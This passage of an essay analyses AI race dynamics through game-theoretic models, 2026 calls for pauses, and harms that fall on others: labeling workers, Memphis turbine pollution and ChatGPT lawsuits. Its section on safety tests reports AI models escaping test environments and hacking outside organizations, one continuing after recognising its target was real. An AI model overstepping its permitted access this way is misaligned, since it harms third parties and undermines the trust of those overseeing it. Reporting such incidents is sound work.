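This result depends on the assumptions that the firms believe being first is enormously valuable and that leaving the race does not protect them from a disaster somebody else causes. Both are plausible for an AI that could kill everyone. The first is more doubtful in an ordinary market, where a company that arrives a few months late can still sell its product.

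In the model, additional firms make the race more dangerous because they shift a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can lower the risk when there are few firms, since they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In that model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice passes an unknown threshold. The risk can be highest with two players, because with more players a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins. In these models, competition can lead firms to take more risk, but the models are poor guides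 to whether five companies are more dangerous than three.

Polborn finds that when players differ in how much they value winning relative to survival, the level of risk depends only on the one who values winning most. The others would lose ground by being stricter without making the world safer, so one reckless company can undo the caution of several others. If winning depends heavily on having the stronger technology, all the players abandon restraint, even though each fears the catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

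Governments may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Rivalry also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to warn developers when a system is becoming dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that these warnings lose much of their value if competition prevents a developer from acting on them.

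### Whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race

One might expect a sufficiently terrible danger to stop everybody. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth *V*. If the system is unsafe, both players lose *D*. In the winner-takes-all case the follower gets nothing from a safe system, so

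leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. Tan calls the range where only the first condition holds the "suicide region."

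For example, if *I* = 10, π = 0.9 and *D* = 500, a player deploys when the prize is worth more than about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than about 67. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to about 122 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

This follows from assuming that, if one player holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same risk. Caution then saves nobody, so the size of the disaster can't affect the decision. Tan defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way. It may fit the last days before a deployment, but it poorly describes the years when companies can watch and respond to each other. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race does, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment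 exceeds the benefit of moving first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Greater danger restrains these firms because one that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too.

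This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or think it might never stop, both may continue until disaster is certain. Better monitoring can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

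Tan's model has a further complication that seems closer to how AI developers talk. A company may believe that it is safer than its rivals. If it expects to succeed with probability π<sub>self</sub> and its rival with probability π<sub>rival</sub>, it gains an extra

*D* × (π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)

from deploying first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." With *D* = 500 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the premium is 50, so the company would pay the cost of 10 and deploy even if the prize were worthless.

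In the two-firm race, a firm that believes it is safer than its rival may hurry out of concern for humanity. Suppose it believes that its own hurried work carries an 8 percent risk and that its rival, which is already hurrying, carries a 15 percent risk. If the firm hurries too, the overall risk is 11.5 percent. If it is careful, the risk is 13 percent, because the more dangerous rival then wins four times in five. Hurrying is the right choice if the firm is correct about itself. But two firms can easily each believe that the other is more dangerous, and they can't both be right.

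### What a successful gamble would bring

Some developers may accept the danger because success would bring them so much. Wealth and a place in history are obvious attractions, and a longer life could be a larger one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, since the people now alive will all die eventually without it. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

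(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such odds if waiting would make it safer. In later versions of the model, he weighs the benefits of further safety work against deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, but it can be much longer if the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. Under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

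The 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls to about 44 percent. At the same discount rate, the limit is about 34 percent for someone who expects to live another 60 years and 62 percent for someone who expects another 20. An elderly chief executive might therefore rationally want to take a risk that would be too high for the company's younger employees. Even without discounting, the limit would be 33 percent if success added only 20 years of life.

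Averaging life expectancy also raises a moral problem. The same arithmetic would make it acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, criticizes Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom chose this focus deliberately and leaves future generations to later work. The criticism matters for deciding what society should do, but less for predicting what a selfish developer will do, since a selfish developer would ignore future generations anyway.

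*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity. It adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because someone who would otherwise have waited might launch if a technique halved the risk.

### Calls for common limits in 2026

Developers' public statements in 2026 fit the idea that they want to slow down together but not alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

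On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted a way to slow down later if necessary. Zvi also stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

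In September Amodei went further and advocated slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for common limits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much limits on research effort could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Gan chose the rule to maximize the companies' combined payoff, ignoring harm to the public, so even entirely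 selfish companies would together prefer to take almost four times as long.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a hypothetical scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of going slower also depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing with time. The comparison is more informative about incentives than about the actual danger.

Gan also separates two reasons companies race. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. But these shares depend on which reason Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap at the higher risk and 44 percent at the lower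 one. Making victory less valuable could therefore help a good deal, but at the lower risk, the fact that each company bears only part of the danger matters slightly more. Tan proposes weakening the contest by sharing the winner's profits, because a firm that gets half the prize either way has no reason to rush.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limits or penalties. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, though the audits could still lower the risk. Even if every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

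Critics suspect the companies want rules that protect their own position, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita's more charitable explanation is that companies may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Both explanations can be true of the same company. In the two-firm race at *D* = 200, a rule that made both firms careful would raise each firm's payoff from 12.5 to 37.5. A rule that slowed only its rival would raise a firm's payoff to 42. A selfish firm therefore has good reason to support a fair rule, but even more reason to lobby for an unfair one. The details of a proposal are more revealing than the proposer's warnings, especially whether it would limit the proposer's own fastest work and whether small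 competitors could afford to comply.

Companies also have good reasons to resist a binding limit. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. If a rule covered only American companies, they would still face Chinese rivals that it did not bind.

AI developers can sometimes stop on their own, however. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to pause, so this is weak evidence that fear for their own lives restrains developers. But the company did stop work in response to a danger that had already materialized, without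 waiting for its rivals.

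## AI risks that still fall on other people

Human extinction would kill AI developers too, but most of AI's smaller harms fall on people who had no part in the decisions that caused them.

| Harm | Who bears it | What protects the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone | Nothing |
| Engineered epidemic | Mainly people without early warning, isolation or medicine | Early knowledge, money, a remote home |
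| Loss of control limited to some systems or countries | People who depend on those systems | Distance and better computer security |
| Hacking by AI agents during tests | Outside organizations and their customers | Separation between the tests and the developer's own systems |
| Harmful chatbot conversations | Users and anyone they hurt | Knowledge of the product's limits |
| Exhaust from a data center's gas turbines | Neighbors | Living somewhere else |
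| Labeling disturbing text | Contract workers | Hiring someone else to do it |

Even the risk of extinction may not worry everyone in charge. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter cited reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had privately called it sentimental to try to prevent extinction by AI and saw superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had said publicly that such fears were overhyped.

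### Workers who label disturbing text

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, some of it involving children. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such text from users. TIME reported in January 2023 that about three dozen workers in Kenya took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and said that pay could reach $3.74 an hour after tax.

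All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They knew what they were reading, but a job applicant can't easily foresee the effects of reading such material for months. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered counseling, limited workers' exposure and let them refuse tasks without penalty. The workers said counseling was rare and unhelpful. The filter made ChatGPT safer for its users, but the risk fell on workers who earned very little from it.

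### Neighbors of the Memphis turbines

In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a supercomputer in south Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood. Some city council members learned about it from the news. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, had counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, none with an air permit. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

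xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and that the rules let them run for up to a year without a permit. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15. Tests for the city had found no dangerous levels of pollution, though they did not cover ozone. University of Tennessee researchers found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide close to the site had risen by 79 percent. Both results could be right, since a few days of testing can miss a peak. The neighborhood already had heavy industry and a lot of asthma, so a family there would find it as hard to prove what caused a child's illness as the families downwind of Nevada did.

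### Users named in the lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say these risks were foreseeable (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

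One state's complaint, quoted by Sentinel Colorado, describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him and helped him prepare. In response to an earlier suit by Raine's parents, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

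OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Most of them would presumably have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have got help from the chatbot, so the figure measures how many people could be affected, not how many were harmed. Still, a small change in how a model responds could matter to many people.

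People who never used ChatGPT may also have been harmed. Florida sued OpenAI in June, drawing on chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman personally as a defendant, which probably gives a chief executive more reason to worry about users than a suit against the company alone. Chat logs make these cases easier to argue than fallout cases because they record what the product wrote to the user and when.

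OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

### Organizations hacked during safety tests

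From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had turned off the safeguards it uses for the public. OpenAI (2026) writes that the models were trying to find the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on four other services. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that OpenAI's models had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models.

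Nobody could have warned Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not expect its models to leave the test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public.

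Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, but the safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to an openly available Chinese model. Hugging Face was still subject to restrictions that the tester had removed.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organizations, starting in April. In the worst case, they accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. The company finished identifying the incidents on 24 July and notified the organizations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-ins.

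ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes these incidents as escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had also told the models that everything was a simulation. These circumstances explain much of the models' behavior, but one of the three models recognized that its target was real and continued. The newest model stopped when it recognized this, but it had already broken in.

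Anthropic ran the tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This sensible precaution protected Anthropic but not the three organizations.

These companies told their victims much sooner than the Public Health Service told uranium miners about lung cancer. Hugging Face was in a position like Kodak's in 1951 because it could detect the intrusion itself. The organizations that Anthropic's models hacked depended on Anthropic to look for the intrusions.

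Fifteen states have demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The European Union may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

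The text labeling and the hacking tests were both meant to make AI safer. Someone who believes their work may help save humanity can easily see a few hacked companies or distressed workers as a minor, acceptable harm, much as weapons officials accepted harm to others when they thought the bomb was preventing a world war.

### Disasters that developers could survive

Some disasters between these harms and extinction could kill millions of people but spare most of those responsible. One example is an epidemic of a virus that somebody designed with an AI's help. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had a stock of antibiotics, gas masks and other supplies, and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. A lethal synthetic virus was among the scenarios he had in mind. He said in 2023 that none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong, which is true of extinction, but it might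 help a good deal in an epidemic.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 2 percent of the world's people, and a developer with early warning and a remote home would face a tenth of the average risk. A 1 percent chance of such an epidemic means 1.6 million expected deaths, a fiftieth of the expected deaths from a 1 percent chance of extinction. The developer's own risk of dying in the epidemic is 1 in 50,000, which is 500 times smaller than their risk from extinction. A developer who would pay $10 million for their own safety to remove the extinction risk would therefore pay only $20,000 to remove the epidemic risk.

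COVID-19 gives some idea of how much wealth protects people. By early 2022, more than three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries. Power offered less protection before there were vaccines. Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, was in intensive care in April 2020. A developer who knew about an outbreak before governments did would be better able to protect themselves than Johnson was.

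A loss of control over AI could also affect only part of the world. Anthropic's models gained access partly through weak passwords, which suggests that a limited outbreak of rogue AI agents would do the most damage where security is poor, such as at small hospitals or utilities in poor countries. AI companies would probably be among the first to understand what was happening and protect themselves.

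Developers have one reason to fear a partial disaster more than extinction, which is that survivors can sue, prosecute and vote. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so ten million deaths would come to $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners pay nothing more in damages for a worse disaster.

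### Consent to a shared risk

A person who shares a risk may still have no right to impose it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing all four of them. The driver's own risk gives the passengers no reason to agree. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked few if any of the eight billion people a new model might endanger.

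The taxi comparison is slightly unfair because the jump risks so much for so little. A passenger with 40 years left to live would give up nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes, whereas AI might bring enormous benefits, as Häggström acknowledges. A better test of consent is a jump worth making, such as one with a tiny chance of a crash when a sick passenger needs a hospital. If there is time, the driver should still ask the passengers, because they may weigh the danger differently.

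People weigh the risk of extinction from AI differently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2 percent risk would be acceptable for the benefits of AI. Häggström does not give a figure but puts the acceptable risk well below the current one, which he thinks is in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

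Asking everyone for consent is impractical because a single objector could stop any large project. Anything less than a veto for each person would leave some people exposed without their agreement. Häggström therefore rejects individual consent as the standard and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a reasonable standard for one country, but Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. An American election could not give consent on behalf of everyone else, just as it could not for the Marshall Islanders in 1954.

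### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that developers would have trouble getting consent to their present course. In a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 9 percent preferred faster development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that October, and 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In a British poll for Control AI, another campaign group, 60 percent favored outlawing AI smarter than humans.

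The Gallup result is the strongest of these because the question mentioned a cost. Few people will say they want something developed before it is safe, and both campaign groups had an interest in the answer. None of the surveys shows how much people would give up for a slowdown, or how they would vote if it conflicted with something else they wanted. Public disapproval may also fail to change policy, just as French disapproval in the 1966 poll did not stop the Pacific tests.

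### The victims of delay

Supporters of fast development reply that everyone stands to gain from AI, unlike the Marshallese, who gained nothing from the bomb. They add that people who die waiting for a cure never agreed to wait. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost six million lives. On a simple count of deaths, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than

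6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If AI could prevent every death, the figure would be 0.75 points. Unless AI also made lives much longer, counting years of life instead of deaths would usually strengthen the case for waiting, because people who die of ordinary causes are older on average. The argument for speed is therefore strong if the risk is very small or waiting does little to reduce it, but weak if a year of safety work could reduce the risk by even one percentage point.

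People may also stand to benefit from superintelligence without having consented to its risks. Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, but a surgical patient can refuse the operation. A dying person might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, but a healthy 20-year-old might not, and both would face the same risk. Delaying development and speeding it up would each impose consequences on people who disagree, which is a good reason to let the public decide instead of a few companies.

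The harm caused by delay does not justify neglecting precautions that take little time. Better counseling for labelers would not have delayed a cure for cancer. Anthropic says that measures such as checking for internet access before the tests began could have prevented its incidents.
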